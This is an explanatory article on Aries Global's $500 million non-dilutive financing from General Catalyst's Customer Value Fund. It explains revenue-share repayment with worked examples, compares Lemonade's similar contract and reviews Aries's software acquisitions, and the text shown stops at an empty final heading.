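# Aries Global's $500 million from General Catalyst: buying software companies and rebuilding them with AI

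## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Aries Global is a London company that buys established business software companies, adds artificial intelligence (AI) to their products and daily operations, and intends to keep them indefinitely. On 1 December 2026 it announced $500 million in new funding for this work. Aries Global (2026) called it "growth financing" and said the lead provider was the Customer Value Fund (CVF), which belongs to the American investment firm General Catalyst.

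Aries said the money would fund new acquisitions and faster AI work at the companies it owns. Tech.eu's *Aries Global secures $500M to accelerate AI transformation across B2B technology businesses* (2026) also mentions expansion in Europe and North America, and Business Quarter's *Aries Global secures $500m acquisition financing* (2026) mentions hiring for engineering and operations in London, New York and Berlin. Nobody has published how the money will be split among these uses, but acquisitions will presumably take most of it, since a hundred new engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost only $20 million a year.

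The financing is non-dilutive, which means that Aries raised it without issuing new shares. An owner who held 40% of Aries before the deal still holds 40%. Because Aries sold no shares in the deal, the $500 million doesn't indicate what the company is worth. By contrast, if a company sells a fifth of its shares for $500 million, the price implies a value of $2.5 billion for the whole company. Business Quarter says that Aries issues no shares "under this particular arrangement", which leaves open whether it has sold shares at other times.

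Instead of shares, General Catalyst gets a return that depends on the income of the companies Aries buys. The CVF usually pays a company's customer acquisition cost (what the company spends on sales and marketing to win customers), then collects a capped share of the income those customers bring in. Fortune (2024) described this as financing that cost "like an asset". A bank will lend against a delivery van because the van earns money for years, and a subscriber who renews every year is a similar source of income. According to Business Quarter, the Aries deal applies this principle to buying whole companies.

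The CVF may have supplied all of the $500 million or only the largest part. Aries used the words "led by" in its summary of the deal, which normally imply that others took part. But in its headline Aries described the money as coming "from General Catalyst", and neither Aries nor the press has named a second financier.

### Aries Global and General Catalyst

Michael Mitterlehner and Thibaut Ceyrolle founded Aries in 2024, and the company made its first acquisition about two years before the announcement. Business Quarter reports that the group has more than 400 employees and over 6,000 customers in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and North America. Its companies sell software to customers including hospitals, financial firms and public bodies, and some specialise in cybersecurity, financial operations or data analytics. Aries gives them a shared platform, AriesOne, which automates parts of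 sales, customer support and product development.

Aries's totals of 400 employees and 6,000 customers include the staff and customers of the companies it bought, so they reflect how much it has bought but reveal very little about whether those businesses have grown since. Built In's undated company profile, *Aries Global*, lists only 57 employees. Both employee counts can be right if the smaller one covers only the central team or dates from before most of the purchases. The size of the central team limits how many products Aries can rebuild at once, because Aries sends its own engineers into the companies it acquires.

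Axial is a marketplace where business owners look for buyers, and its listing *Aries Global* describes Aries as a holding company. A holding company exists to own other companies and has no built-in end date. That fits Aries's promise to keep the companies it buys, but the structure doesn't require it to do so.

General Catalyst is much older and larger than Aries Global. It began about 25 years ago as a venture capital firm, an investor that buys minority stakes in young companies and hopes a few of them become very valuable. Its investments have included Airbnb, the payments company Stripe and the defence company Anduril. Axios (2025) reported that General Catalyst had $32 billion in assets under management in January 2025 and was expanding beyond venture capital. It had also approached several large organisations about buying a stake in its holding company, according to the same report.

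General Catalyst has also funded companies with strategies similar to Aries's in other ways. It led a $74 million round for Titan, which buys IT services firms and builds AI into their operations. According to Private Equity Wire's *General Catalyst backs AI-driven IT services platform Titan with $74m investment*, the money came from General Catalyst's $1.5 billion Creation fund, which is separate from the CVF. The difference matters because nothing published about Aries's December financing indicates that it gave General Catalyst a stake in the company.

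### The financial terms, with one example

Most of the argument about whether this deal can work depends on a few measures. A hypothetical software company with 500 customers, each paying $36,000 a year, can illustrate them.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | The yearly value of current subscriptions | 500 × $36,000 = $18 million |
| Retention | The share of recurring revenue that existing customers renew; churn is the share they cancel | Customers renew $16.2 million of the $18 million: 90% retention, 10% churn |
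| EBITDA | Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization | $18 million of revenue less $14.4 million of running costs = $3.6 million |
| Valuation multiple | A company's price divided by its ARR or its EBITDA | A price of $72 million is 4 times ARR, or 20 times EBITDA |

Small differences in retention grow large over time. If retention is 90% a year, the original customers still pay about 59% of the original revenue after five years, compared with about 33% if it is 80%. General Catalyst's return here comes out of future income, so it depends heavily on retention.

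Buyers like EBITDA because it shows what a business earns from its operations before the effects of how its owner financed it. For the same reason, it can make a purchase look better than it is. The $3.6 million in the example leaves out tax and whatever the buyer owes to those who funded the deal. Even before those deductions, it is only 5% of the $72 million price, so the buyer would need 20 years to earn the price back if nothing changed. Doubling EBITDA would cut that to 10 years. A buyer that never plans to sell therefore needs a low price, a real increase in earnings, or both.

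A private equity fund, by contrast, makes most of its profit when it sells companies. It raises money from investors such as pension funds, buys whole companies, often partly with debt, and sells them after some years. Suppose a fund buys the example company for $72 million, increases EBITDA from $3.6 million to $6 million, and sells at the same multiple of 20. It receives $120 million, a gain of $48 million before costs.

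Aries says it will not sell the companies it buys. Beacon Software, another buyer of software companies, says the same, and its founder, Nilam Ganenthiran, calls it the "anti-private equity firm". The Next Web's *An ‘anti-private-equity’ startup raised $225M to buy Main Street software* contrasts this approach with that of owners who cut costs and leave within five to seven years. If the owner never sells, an investor who expects to profit from a sale has little to gain, but a financier who takes a share of income can collect it along the way.

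A roll-up is a strategy of buying many companies in one field and running them as a group. If ten companies like the one above each spend $1 million on accounting and administration, and a shared team can do the same work for $4 million in total, the group's EBITDA rises from $36 million to $42 million. Buyers also tend to pay higher multiples for large companies than for small ones, so a group can be worth more than its parts cost even if none of them has improved. This second gain remains mostly unrealized if the owner keeps all the companies.

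In an AI roll-up, the owner expects AI to improve the companies it buys. Renbarger (2025), in *AI Roll-Up Deals Accelerate as Top VC Firms Edge Towards Private Equity*, wrote that the strategy had "gone mainstream" among large venture capital firms, naming General Catalyst, Thrive Capital and 8VC. She said these firms had adopted the private equity method of buying older businesses and trying to make them perform better, and believed AI would set them apart. Aries fits the description, except that it buys companies whose product is already software.

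### Stated, reported and undisclosed

Aries has stated the amount, the lead financier and the broad purposes of the funding. It has also made claims about its business that outsiders cannot check. Aries Global's undated job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes the company as a group of profitable software companies that invests about $200 million a year from "permanent capital", meaning money it does not have to return by a set date. At that rate, $500 million would cover two and a half years of investment. The new money would differ from permanent capital, however, because General Catalyst expects to be paid from the income that the acquisitions produce.

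Most of the other details come from press reports. Business Quarter is the main source for the size of the group and for how General Catalyst's return is tied to the acquired companies' income. CFi.CN's *AI收购明星Aries获5亿融资 转向更大规模交易* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Aries has completed more than ten deals, mostly for companies with annual recurring revenue (ARR) of $15 million to $20 million, and is now in talks with one whose ARR is $250 million. CFi.CN gives no source, so these figures are best treated as leads to check.

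If the talks are real, they involve a much larger purchase than the earlier targets. At the 4 times ARR used in the example above, a company with $250 million of ARR would cost $1 billion, twice the whole financing. The full $500 million would cover only 2 times ARR, so to pay more, Aries would have to find money elsewhere or persuade the seller to wait for part of the payment. At the same 4 times ARR, targets of the earlier size would cost $60 million to $80 million each, and $500 million would buy six to eight of them.

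The label "growth financing" settles very little, because investors use it for loans, for income-sharing deals and sometimes for purchases of shares. Motive, an AI company, used the same label in September 2026 for more than $1.3 billion meant for its platform and its sales and marketing teams, according to Law360's *AI Biz Motive Secures $1.3B From General Catalyst*. What would settle the matter is the contract between Aries and General Catalyst, and its detailed terms remain private. The main gaps are these:

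- The price. Neither party has disclosed what share of income General Catalyst collects, or the point at which its claim ends. The CVF normally works with a capped return, a fixed limit on what it can collect, but neither company has published a cap for Aries.
- The meaning of "income". In the example above, 10% of revenue would be $1.8 million a year, half of the company's EBITDA. Ten per cent of EBITDA would be $360,000. The same percentage can be a heavy burden or a light one, depending on what the contract counts.
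- The repayment rules. It is unclear when payments start, what happens if an acquired company earns less than planned, and whether General Catalyst could then turn to the income of companies Aries already owned.
- The amount drawn. Financings of this kind often set a ceiling, and the borrower takes the money in stages as it finds uses for it. Aries has not said how much of the $500 million it has received.
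- Aries's revenue and profit. The word "profitable" in a job advertisement comes with no figures, and no published accounts of the group accompany the announcement.

Aries has not published accounts, and the available figures give only a doubtful estimate of its revenue. If the ten companies it bought each had ARR of $15 million to $20 million, the range CFi.CN gives, they would have brought Aries $150 million to $200 million of ARR at the time of purchase. That is $375,000 to $500,000 for each of its 400 employees, well above what small business software companies usually manage. Perhaps some of the ten companies were much smaller than that range, Aries has cut staff since buying them, or one of the published numbers is wrong.

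## How the Customer Value Fund pays out and is repaid

A subscription company spends money up front to win a customer and earns it back over months or years. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mostly online, said in 2023 that it took about 24 months to recover the cost of winning a customer. If a company spends $10 million a month on sales and marketing and recovers each month's spending evenly over the next 24 months, it has about $125 million tied up at any time in customers who have not yet paid back their cost. If it doubles its monthly spending, that amount eventually doubles too. Growth can therefore leave a company short of cash even if all its customers turn out to be profitable.

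Young companies usually fill this gap by selling shares. General Catalyst began offering an alternative around 2018 or 2019 and argued for it publicly in 2023, soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed. According to General Catalyst's *The Unbundling of "Growth" Equity*, most founders own less than 20% of their company by the time it lists on a stock exchange, whereas Microsoft's founders still owned almost 80%. This comparison, from a firm selling the alternative, leaves out what the shares were worth. A founder with 15% of a company that grew large on investors' money can be richer than one with 80% of a company that stayed small.

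The stronger part of the argument is that spending on sales and marketing can be less risky than spending on engineering. A company that spends $10 million on engineers may end up with something worth nothing or billions, but General Catalyst expects the same amount spent on selling an already successful product to bring a return within a predictable range over two to three years. Selling shares to pay for something that predictable is expensive, because the new shareholders also get a permanent claim on everything the engineers build. Ordinary loans are cheaper, but they fall due on fixed dates whether or not the new customers have paid. The argument holds as long as past customers are a good guide to future ones, which a new competitor or a jump in advertising prices can change.

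### The repayment rule

The CVF provides up to 80% of a company's monthly sales and marketing budget, according to Axios' *General Catalyst offers startups a new alternative*, published in 2024. The customers who join in a given month or quarter form a cohort, and the fund treats each cohort as a separate investment. It collects a share of the income from each cohort up to the cap, and takes the loss if that share never covers its investment.

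The rule is short in symbols. Let *A* be the amount advanced, *I*ₜ the cohort's income in month *t*, *s* the fund's share of that income and *C* the cap. After *T* months the fund has collected

*R* = the smaller of *C* and *s* × (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₜ), with the sum running to month *T*.

The fund's profit is *R* − *A*, which cannot exceed *C* − *A*. If income stops while *R* is below *A*, the fund loses *A* − *R* and the company owes nothing more for that cohort.

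In an invented example, a company spends $10 million on sales and marketing in one month. The fund advances $8 million of it and can collect at most $9.2 million in return. The new customers pay $1 million a month, and the fund takes half. The table shows how the fund does in this case and in some worse ones. In the last three rows, its monthly share starts at $500,000 and shrinks steadily as customers cancel.

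| What happens | The fund collects | Result for the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Its share stays at $500,000 a month | $9.2 million, by month 19 | Gains $1.2 million |
| Its share is only $250,000 a month | $9.2 million, by month 37 | Gains $1.2 million |
| Its share is $500,000, but income stops after 12 months | $6 million | Loses $2 million |
| Annual retention is 90% | $9.2 million, by month 20 | Gains $1.2 million |
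| Annual retention is 50% | About $8.9 million, over many years | Gains about $0.9 million |
| Annual retention is 40% | About $6.8 million, over many years | Loses about $1.2 million |

Ordinary cancellations barely affect the fund in this example because it gets its money back so quickly. It loses money only if annual retention falls below about 46%. If customers paid back more slowly, with the fund's share starting at $250,000 a month, it would need retention of about 68% to recover its $8 million. Retention would matter even more to a financier of company purchases, which take far longer than an advertising campaign to pay for themselves.

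Slow payment also lowers the fund's return even when the fund reaches the cap. The return is about 19% a year if the fund collects $9.2 million by month 19, but about 9.5% if that takes until month 37.

That result depends on the cap being a fixed sum, which is how General Catalyst describes it. A contract can instead cap the fund's annual rate of return, as Lemonade's does. With a cap of 16% a year in the same example, the company would pay about $9 million over 18 months if its customers paid at the faster pace, and about $10.3 million over 42 months if they paid at the slower one. The company would therefore bear the cost of slow-paying customers, which the fund bears when the cap is a fixed sum. Which kind of cap applies to Aries, if either, is undisclosed.

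Pranav Singhvi, who co-heads the fund, gave the clearest account of how it sets its caps in a comment on Cummings's blog post *Customer Value SaaS Financing*. Cummings had guessed that the fund might collect twice what it advanced. Singhvi replied that it bases the cap on the cohort's expected gross margin, meaning revenue less the direct cost of serving those customers. He wrote that repayment has no fixed timetable and that the company never pays more than the fund's target return, though it may pay less. Companies in the programme took 9 to 40 months to earn back their sales and marketing spending. A friend of Cummings put the target return at 12% to 14%, with repayment in 12 to 18 months, but that is second-hand and Lemonade's rate was higher.

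Singhvi also wrote that the fund often encourages companies to spend more on sales and marketing. The fund has an incentive to do this because it earns a return on every dollar it advances, up to the cap. Extra marketing usually brings in customers who cost more to win or leave sooner, and the fund can still reach its cap on a cohort that earns the company very little. The company's protection is that it chooses the budget and pays at least 20% of it.

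### Lemonade's terms

Lemonade is the best public example of one of these contracts because, as a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, it must disclose its main financing agreements. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Lemonade signed a "Customer Investment Agreement" with a General Catalyst company in June 2023. General Catalyst committed up to $150 million for spending through the end of 2024, another $140 million through 2025 and another $200 million for 2026. It advances up to 80% of what Lemonade calls growth spend.

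General Catalyst collects up to 16% of the premiums that each monthly cohort pays, as Lemonade explained when it launched the programme. It stops once it has recovered its advance plus an annual return of 16%. Lemonade's average customer paid $414 a year at the end of 2025, so General Catalyst would collect at most about $66 a year from such a customer. Lemonade expected each cohort to finish repaying in about two to three years.

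The next table shows how the programme grew. Lemonade's growth spending figures for the first two years come from TipRanks, and the 2025 figure is an estimate based on the increase in advertising costs in the annual report. The 2023 balance comes from edgar.tools, which republishes company accounts, and the other amounts come from the annual report.

| Year | Growth spending | Owed to General Catalyst at year end | Interest expense |
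|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $55 million | $15 million | $0.4 million |
| 2024 | $122 million | $83.4 million | $6.2 million |
| 2025 | About $188 million | $158.1 million | $17.3 million |

The interest for 2025 is about 14% of the average of the opening and closing balances. A return of 16% a year, charged monthly, would come to about 15%. Lemonade therefore seems to be paying close to the maximum, as happens when customers stay as long as the financier expected. Lemonade's annual dollar retention, which counts price rises and extra policies as well as cancellations, was 85% in 2025 and 86% the year before.

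Lemonade estimated in 2023 that its spending on winning customers returned about 50% a year, so it could pay 16% a year for most of the money and keep the difference. Because it would put in only a fifth of the total, it expected the return on its own share to rise to about 90%, much as a mortgage increases a homebuyer's return when house prices rise. The 50% and 90% figures were Lemonade's own forecasts, published while it was promoting the programme.

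Lemonade had 2.98 million customers at the end of 2025, up 23% in a year, although it still lost $165.5 million. It's hard to say how much of that growth the financing caused. Lemonade had deliberately slowed its growth before 2023, partly because money was expensive and partly because regulators had not yet approved the higher prices it needed. Regulators were approving those prices as the programme began, so Lemonade would probably have increased its spending without General Catalyst, though more slowly.

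General Catalyst's disclosed commitment to Lemonade ends on 31 December 2026. From the next day, the reinsurer Hannover Re will fund Lemonade under a very similar contract, according to Lemonade's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors. Hannover Re can fund up to 80% of growth spending, with a maximum of $20 million per cohort, and can have up to $150 million outstanding during 2027 and $250 million during 2028. The contract caps its return at the interest rate on three-year US government debt plus 5.8 percentage points. If the government rate were 4%, the cap would be 9.8%. On the $158.1 million that Lemonade owed at the end of 2025, the difference between 9.8% and 16% is almost $10 million a year.

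*Lemonade enters into $250m business financing agreement with Hannover Re* (Gallin, 2026) called the contract essentially an extension of the earlier programme. The lower price suggests that General Catalyst's 16% included a premium for going first, before others had seen how Lemonade's customers would repay, and that other financiers can copy the product. Hannover Re was unusually well placed to do so, because it already insured part of Lemonade's risks and knew the business.

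### Larger commitments, and the size of the fund

By 2024 the fund had financed more than 40 companies, most of which General Catalyst had not previously invested in. Typical customers had annual revenue of $30 million to $750 million and spent $2 million to $20 million a month on sales and marketing, Axios reported. Early users who recommended the product in General Catalyst's essay included the data company Fivetran, the telehealth company Ro and the business travel company Travelperk.

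The fund's commitments then grew, and in 2025 it committed $1 billion to Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant and had annual revenue of more than $700 million. The money was for sales and marketing, but it freed Grammarly's existing cash for acquisitions, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. Selling new shares would have been awkward because investors had valued Grammarly at $13 billion in 2021, near the top of the market, and one of them said it was now worth significantly less. Through the fund, Grammarly could raise $1 billion without publishing a lower valuation.

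If Grammarly spent half its revenue, $350 million a year, on sales and marketing, the fund's 80% share would be $280 million a year, and the $1 billion would last more than three years.

Several more deals followed in 2026. The AI video company Mirage (2026) announced $75 million from the fund in March, and the skincare company Musely received $360 million from it. Félix, which lets people send money to Latin America through WhatsApp, received $113 million in September. General Catalyst also provided $450 million to Function, which sells blood tests by yearly subscription (Dorbian, 2026). The largest deal was Motive's financing of more than $1.3 billion, though Law360 attributes it to General Catalyst as a whole rather than to the fund, and its terms may differ from those of a marketing advance.

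The fund's current size is uncertain. In 2024 Singhvi told Axios that it was managing assets "in the 10 figures" (at least $1 billion) and paying out "nine figures" (at least $100 million) a month. These figures are consistent, since a fund that advanced $100 million every month and got each advance back evenly over 18 months would have about $950 million outstanding at any time.

Since then the fund has committed about $1.5 billion to Grammarly, Musely, Mirage and Félix alone. The total is more than $3.3 billion with Motive and Aries, if all of their money comes from the fund. It does not need all that cash at once, because companies draw the money gradually and repayments from old cohorts can pay for new ones, but the fund has probably grown a lot since 2024.

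The CVF has its own limited partners, outside investors who supply the money and leave decisions to the fund's manager. BusinessGhana reported that the CVF was not part of the $8 billion General Catalyst raised in 2024. General Catalyst's *Announcing Fund XII* splits that sum into about $4.5 billion for its main venture funds, the $1.5 billion for its Creation fund and $2 billion in separately managed accounts. General Catalyst has not publicly named the CVF's investors or disclosed their returns, so outsiders cannot tell how often cohorts have failed to repay.

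### Is it debt?

General Catalyst presents the fund as something other than debt. It "only gets paid if and when the company gets paid", its essay says, and the company never has to repay an advance from its other money. *CAPITAL*, on General Catalyst's website, describes the fund as a way to avoid relying solely on equity or debt.

Others have called it debt. HedgeCo.Net's *Félix Raised $200 Million in a Series C Anchored by a16z Equity* (2026) describes the fund's $113 million as a "debt facility". Félix raised the other $87 million by selling shares. Intelligent Insurer's *Hannover Re finds a new way to fund favourite insurtech cedant* (2026) calls the nearly identical Hannover Re contract a "variable rate revolving debt structure". Journalists use such labels loosely, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

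Lemonade's accounts are stronger evidence. Lemonade lists the money it owes General Catalyst as "borrowings" among its liabilities, records the cost as interest, and names the agreement as one of its principal risks. It reported the Hannover Re contract to investors under the heading for new financial obligations. In 2023 Lemonade had stressed that General Catalyst received no shares, no claim on its assets and no power to restrict how it ran the business, but a loan can also have all of those terms.

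In the example above, where income stops after 12 months, the fund has collected $6 million of its $8 million and loses the other $2 million. With an ordinary $8 million loan, the company would still owe the $2 million plus interest, and the lender could pursue its other assets. Lemonade said General Catalyst could not even use income from customers acquired in a good month to cover losses on those acquired in a bad month.

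Lawyers and bankers call a loan with that kind of limit non-recourse debt, which is the most accurate name for what the CVF provides. Like a lender, the fund gets its money back plus a limited return and has no further share in the company's success. General Catalyst is right that the fund takes a risk most lenders would refuse, but the financing is still debt, even though the firm suggests otherwise.

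It also exaggerates the contrast with older products. General Catalyst groups revenue-based financing with loans that have fixed repayments, but revenue-based payments also vary with the company's performance. In Cummings's example, a lender provides $1 million and takes 10% of all the company's revenue for three years. If revenue is $5 million, $6 million and $8 million, the lender collects $1.9 million, or less if the company grows more slowly. The CVF's real advantages are that it has a cap and leaves the company's earlier customers out of the calculation.

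In Lemonade's contract, "performance" means that customers keep paying, whether or not Lemonade profits from them. General Catalyst takes its share from premiums, before claims. If a storm or a run of expensive vet bills made one month's customers unprofitable, Lemonade would have to pay the claims and still owe General Catalyst up to 16% of the premiums.

Companies also risk losing the next advance. The fund cannot demand early repayment merely because a cohort is weak, but it commits money only for set periods and has good reason to offer less after poor results. The Hannover Re contract includes financial conditions that Lemonade must meet and grounds for ending the commitment. A company that relies on a financier for 80% of its marketing would, if it lost that funding, have to cut its growth or find new money quickly, probably at a bad moment.

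### Clearco and Pipe

Some earlier companies that also financed start-ups without taking shares ran into serious trouble. Clearco, a Canadian financier, grew quickly and raised money from SoftBank's Vision Fund in 2021. By late 2023 it had laid off staff, changed its leadership and retreated from several countries to North America, where it offered a single product. Its $60 million rescue financing included shares issued to two investors who had bought a $60 million loan that Clearco owed to Silicon Valley Bank. Pipe, another provider, replaced its leadership and stopped lending directly. Axios, which described both cases, pointed to rising borrowing costs and the risk of having unstable start-ups as customers.

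General Catalyst responds to doubts about this kind of financing by saying that payments depend on performance, so a company whose growth stalls does not have to repay by a fixed date. This protects the company but increases the risk to the fund's investors, who lose every dollar the company is excused from paying.

The fund's main protections are its choice of customers, its monthly advances and its source of capital. Its customers are larger than the start-ups that many earlier providers served, and they have years of data on how long their subscribers stay. Because the fund advances money month by month, it can notice a weak cohort before financing many more like it. Its capital comes from limited partners, who usually cannot withdraw on short notice, whereas a bank can decline to renew a loan. Whether the fund also borrows, as Clearco did, is not public.

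The recent deals weaken some of this protection. With 40 customers of similar size, one failure would cost the fund a small part of its assets. Grammarly's $1 billion could equal everything the fund managed in 2024, and if Grammarly drew most of it, a sudden loss of its subscribers would cause the fund a large loss. General-purpose AI models are also now good at writing assistance, so Grammarly's past retention may be a poor guide to how long its next customers will stay.

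## The companies Aries has bought and how it keeps them

Aries assembled a group of business software companies, little known outside their fields, in about two years. General Catalyst's return from Aries depends on those companies' customers. One Aries founder came from private equity and the other from software sales, and their acquisitions reflect both backgrounds.

### The founders and their original idea

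Michael Mitterlehner, the chief executive, has spent much of his career investing in companies. The Org's undated profile, *Michael Mitterlehner*, lists jobs at Goldman Sachs and at the investment firms Vitruvian Partners and L Catterton, where he was a partner. He also co-founded Lazada, a South-East Asian online marketplace that the Chinese company Alibaba later took over.

Thibaut Ceyrolle, the chief revenue officer, built sales teams. From 2017 to 2021 he ran Europe, the Middle East and Africa for Snowflake, an American company whose software stores and analyses data in the cloud. He was its first employee in the region and set up offices in 14 countries, according to Atomico (2023), a London venture capital firm that hired him to help its start-ups sell.

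Aries Global Software Holding Limited, apparently one of the group's holding companies, is a British company formed on 19 December 2023. CorpSignals' *Aries Global Software Holding Limited*, a page of republished company data, lists five employees and about £8.5 million of current assets (cash and other items due to become cash within a year). These figures are a poor guide to the wider group, because current assets normally exclude long-term holdings in subsidiaries and most of the group's staff work elsewhere.

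Aries first presented itself as a "global federation of founder-led software companies" (Velilla, 2025, *Workspace 365 partners with Aries Global to accelerate international growth*). Founders would keep running their businesses, and Aries would help them sell in more countries, largely through cloud marketplaces.

A cloud marketplace is an online shop for business software, run by a large cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Software companies list their products there, and customers can pay through the account they already use to rent computing power. This saves customers from having to approve a new supplier, which can take months in a hospital or a bank. Many large customers have also promised to spend a fixed sum with their cloud provider, and marketplace purchases can count towards it.

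A marketplace looks like a cheap way for a company with a good product and few salespeople to reach customers, but a listing doesn't guarantee many. Work 365, a billing product that Aries now owns, has 15 ratings on Microsoft Marketplace and one on Azure Marketplace. Business customers rarely leave ratings, so these numbers are a poor guide to sales, but buyers of such specialised software usually first hear of it from a reseller or salesperson. Aries often cited a "$50 billion" marketplace economy, but that figure is for the whole market and doesn't show how much its own companies sell there.

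Aries has since changed how it describes itself. By September 2025 it called itself an "AI-enabled operating system" for business software companies, and by March 2026 a "permanent home" for founders. It is blunter in its Built In profile: "We acquire sticky SaaS companies". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent by subscription, and it is sticky if they find it hard to leave. The January 2025 announcement already mentioned a central "Growth & AI Infrastructure", but gave more attention to founders and marketplaces. Aries may have changed the emphasis because its work changed, or because investors had become keen on AI roll-ups.

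### Seven known purchases

The earliest known purchase is Workspace 365, a Dutch company that joined Aries in January 2025. Its software lets employees open all their applications and documents from a single screen. More than 2,300 organisations use the software, and the company sells it through over 130 partners. Workspace 365 may not have been Aries's first purchase, because the announcement described it as joining an existing "coalition" of companies.

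Aries then announced three purchases in just over five weeks in the autumn of 2025. DQ Global, from Portsmouth in England, cleans up customer records in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for managing sales and customers. If a hotel has the same guest on file as "J. Smith" and "John Smith", the software can merge the two records. Its customers include the property firm Savills and the hotel group Mandarin Oriental. *Aries Global Partners with DQ Global* (Drew, 2025) presented clean data as something companies need before they can use AI reliably. This is sensible, because an AI system that finds two records for one guest may treat them as two people.

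Aries next bought Add-On Products (2025), a Danish company whose software books meeting rooms and desks through Microsoft's office programs. More than 400 large organisations in 40 countries use it. Three weeks later, Aries bought its first American company, Dock 365 of Jacksonville, Florida. Its software helps legal and purchasing departments draft, approve and renew contracts inside Microsoft 365, so customers needn't move their documents to another system. Dock 365's *Aries Global Acquires Dock365 to Accelerate Automation Within Microsoft-Native Contract Management* (2025) lists the UK and the rest of Europe as its next markets.

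In January 2026 Aries bought most of AppXite (2026), a Latvian company that makes billing software for firms that resell other companies' products. A distributor may sell one customer subscriptions from a dozen software makers through a local reseller, who takes a cut. Some subscriptions are charged by the month and others by use, and AppXite's software calculates how much each party owes the others. It handles about €1 billion of revenue for customers such as Lenovo and the distributor ScanSource. That revenue belongs to the customers, so AppXite's own income must be far smaller.

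Aries then bought the French security company IS Decisions (2026) in March. Its products control who can log in to an organisation's Windows network and flag suspicious use of files. They work with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for tracking an organisation's users and computers. More than 3,000 organisations use the products, including banks, hospitals and governments.

Aries confirmed its latest known purchase, Work 365 of Virginia (no relation to Workspace 365), around the time of the financing. Business Quarter reports that Work 365 provides subscription billing to IT resellers in more than 25 countries. AppXite does a similar job for similar customers, and it already operates in Europe, where Aries plans to expand Work 365. The two products may suit resellers of different sizes. If they don't, Aries will have to either pay to develop two versions of the same product or merge them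 and ask some customers to switch.

CFi.CN reports that Aries has completed more than ten deals. If so, at least four are missing from this list of seven. Some of those probably took place between September 2025 and March 2026, when Aries expanded fastest and the number of countries it said it operated in rose from seven to 14. The four known purchases in that period would not easily explain the increase, but this is weak evidence because one company can have offices in several countries.

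The published customer numbers suggest that the missing companies have few customers. Workspace 365, IS Decisions and Add-On Products together had about 5,700, and Business Quarter gives "over 6,000" for the whole group. Unless the true total is well above 6,000, that leaves only a few hundred for the other four known companies and all the missing ones. If those eight or more companies each had ARR of $15 million and they had 500 customers in total, each customer would have to pay an average of $240,000 a year. Distributors might pay AppXite that much, but it's a lot for contract management or data cleaning. The figures suggest that several purchases were smaller than the $15 million to $20 million that CFi.CN calls typical, or that Aries leaves some customers out of its total.

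### What Aries looks for

When he bought Add-On Products, Mitterlehner described the ideal target as "founder-built, customer-trusted, and embedded in a mission-critical workflow". The known purchases mostly fit this description. DQ Global dates from 1995, Add-On Products and IS Decisions from 2000, and Workspace 365 from 2010. AppXite, founded in 2017, is the youngest whose founding date is public. These companies had been selling their products for years before Aries bought them, which gives a buyer a long record of how many customers renew.

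Their software is also hard to replace. A reseller that drops its billing system has to move every customer, price and contract to another one, and a mistake can mean wrong invoices. Customers may therefore stay even if a rival product is somewhat better or cheaper. This helps a financier who collects a share of income over several years, but it can also make an owner lazy, because customers will put up with a neglected product for some time before leaving.

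How well these companies keep their customers is unknown. The IS Decisions announcement mentions "exceptional retention" and the Dock 365 announcement mentions high loyalty, but neither gives a number. The oldest known deal is less than two years old, so there has been little time to see whether the change of owner affected renewals.

The clearest pattern is reliance on Microsoft. At least six of the seven products run on Microsoft's software, connect closely to it or help other companies resell it. This makes the companies easier to manage as a group, since they can share resellers, and engineers can use what they learn about Microsoft's systems at one company when they work at another. It also exposes most of the group to Microsoft's decisions, since Microsoft can change its reseller rules or add a competing feature to programs customers already pay for. Many organisations are also moving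 from Microsoft's Active Directory to its cloud counterpart, Entra ID, and IS Decisions is extending its products to cover both.

The companies serve regulated fields less consistently. IS Decisions sells to defence, finance and healthcare organisations, which must be able to show who had access to their data. Contract software also helps companies show that they follow the rules. But DQ Global's named customers include a hotel group and a kitchen appliance maker, and the billing companies mainly serve the IT trade. Aries's healthcare and public sector customers may mostly be customers of IS Decisions and the companies missing from the list.

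### How a sale to Aries works

None of the seven deals has a public price, but the announcements show that Aries often buys only part of a company and usually leaves its managers in charge.

| Company | What Aries bought | Who runs it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace 365 | All the shares of two outside investors; percentage undisclosed | The existing managers, led by the two founders |
| DQ Global | Share not stated | The former chief operating officer; the founder retired |
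| Add-On Products | Share not stated | The existing chief executive |
| Dock 365 | Share not stated | No change announced |
| AppXite | A majority; the IT company Atea keeps a large minority | The existing managers |
| IS Decisions | A majority | A new chief executive, Chris Bunn |
| Work 365 | Share not stated | The existing chief executive, Ismail Nalwala |

Two investors, Value Creation Capital and Oost NL, sold all their shares in Workspace 365, while the founders stayed. Silicon Canals reported that the company is now "jointly owned" by the founders and Aries. Of Aries's deals, this one comes closest to the original idea of a federation. Aries's control is also least certain here, because nobody has said whether it holds more than half the shares.

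AppXite's other main owner, Atea, is also one of its customers. Owning part of AppXite gives Atea an extra reason to remain a customer, which makes some of AppXite's income safer.

"Founder-led" is now used loosely for these companies. DQ Global announced that it would "remain founder-led" even though its founder, Martin Doyle, was retiring. His successor, Conor Doyle, was already a senior manager there, which gives customers some continuity. Small companies often come up for sale because their founders are retiring, so a buyer that insisted on founders staying would miss many good companies.

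Aries seems to keep the names of the companies it buys. It has promised to keep the AppXite and Work 365 brands and to let Add-On Products operate independently, and none of the other announcements mentions a new name. Keeping a name avoids alarming customers and the resellers who recommend the product. But a satisfied customer of one company may never learn that Aries owns the others, which makes it harder to sell that customer a second product.

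Aries also isn't entitled to all the profit of a company it only partly owns. If it owns 60% of a company that pays out $2 million in profit, Aries receives $1.2 million and the other shareholders receive $800,000. Accounting rules would normally let the group report all of that company's revenue because it controls the business, so the group's total revenue can overstate what is available to Aries and its financiers.

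### Indefinite ownership

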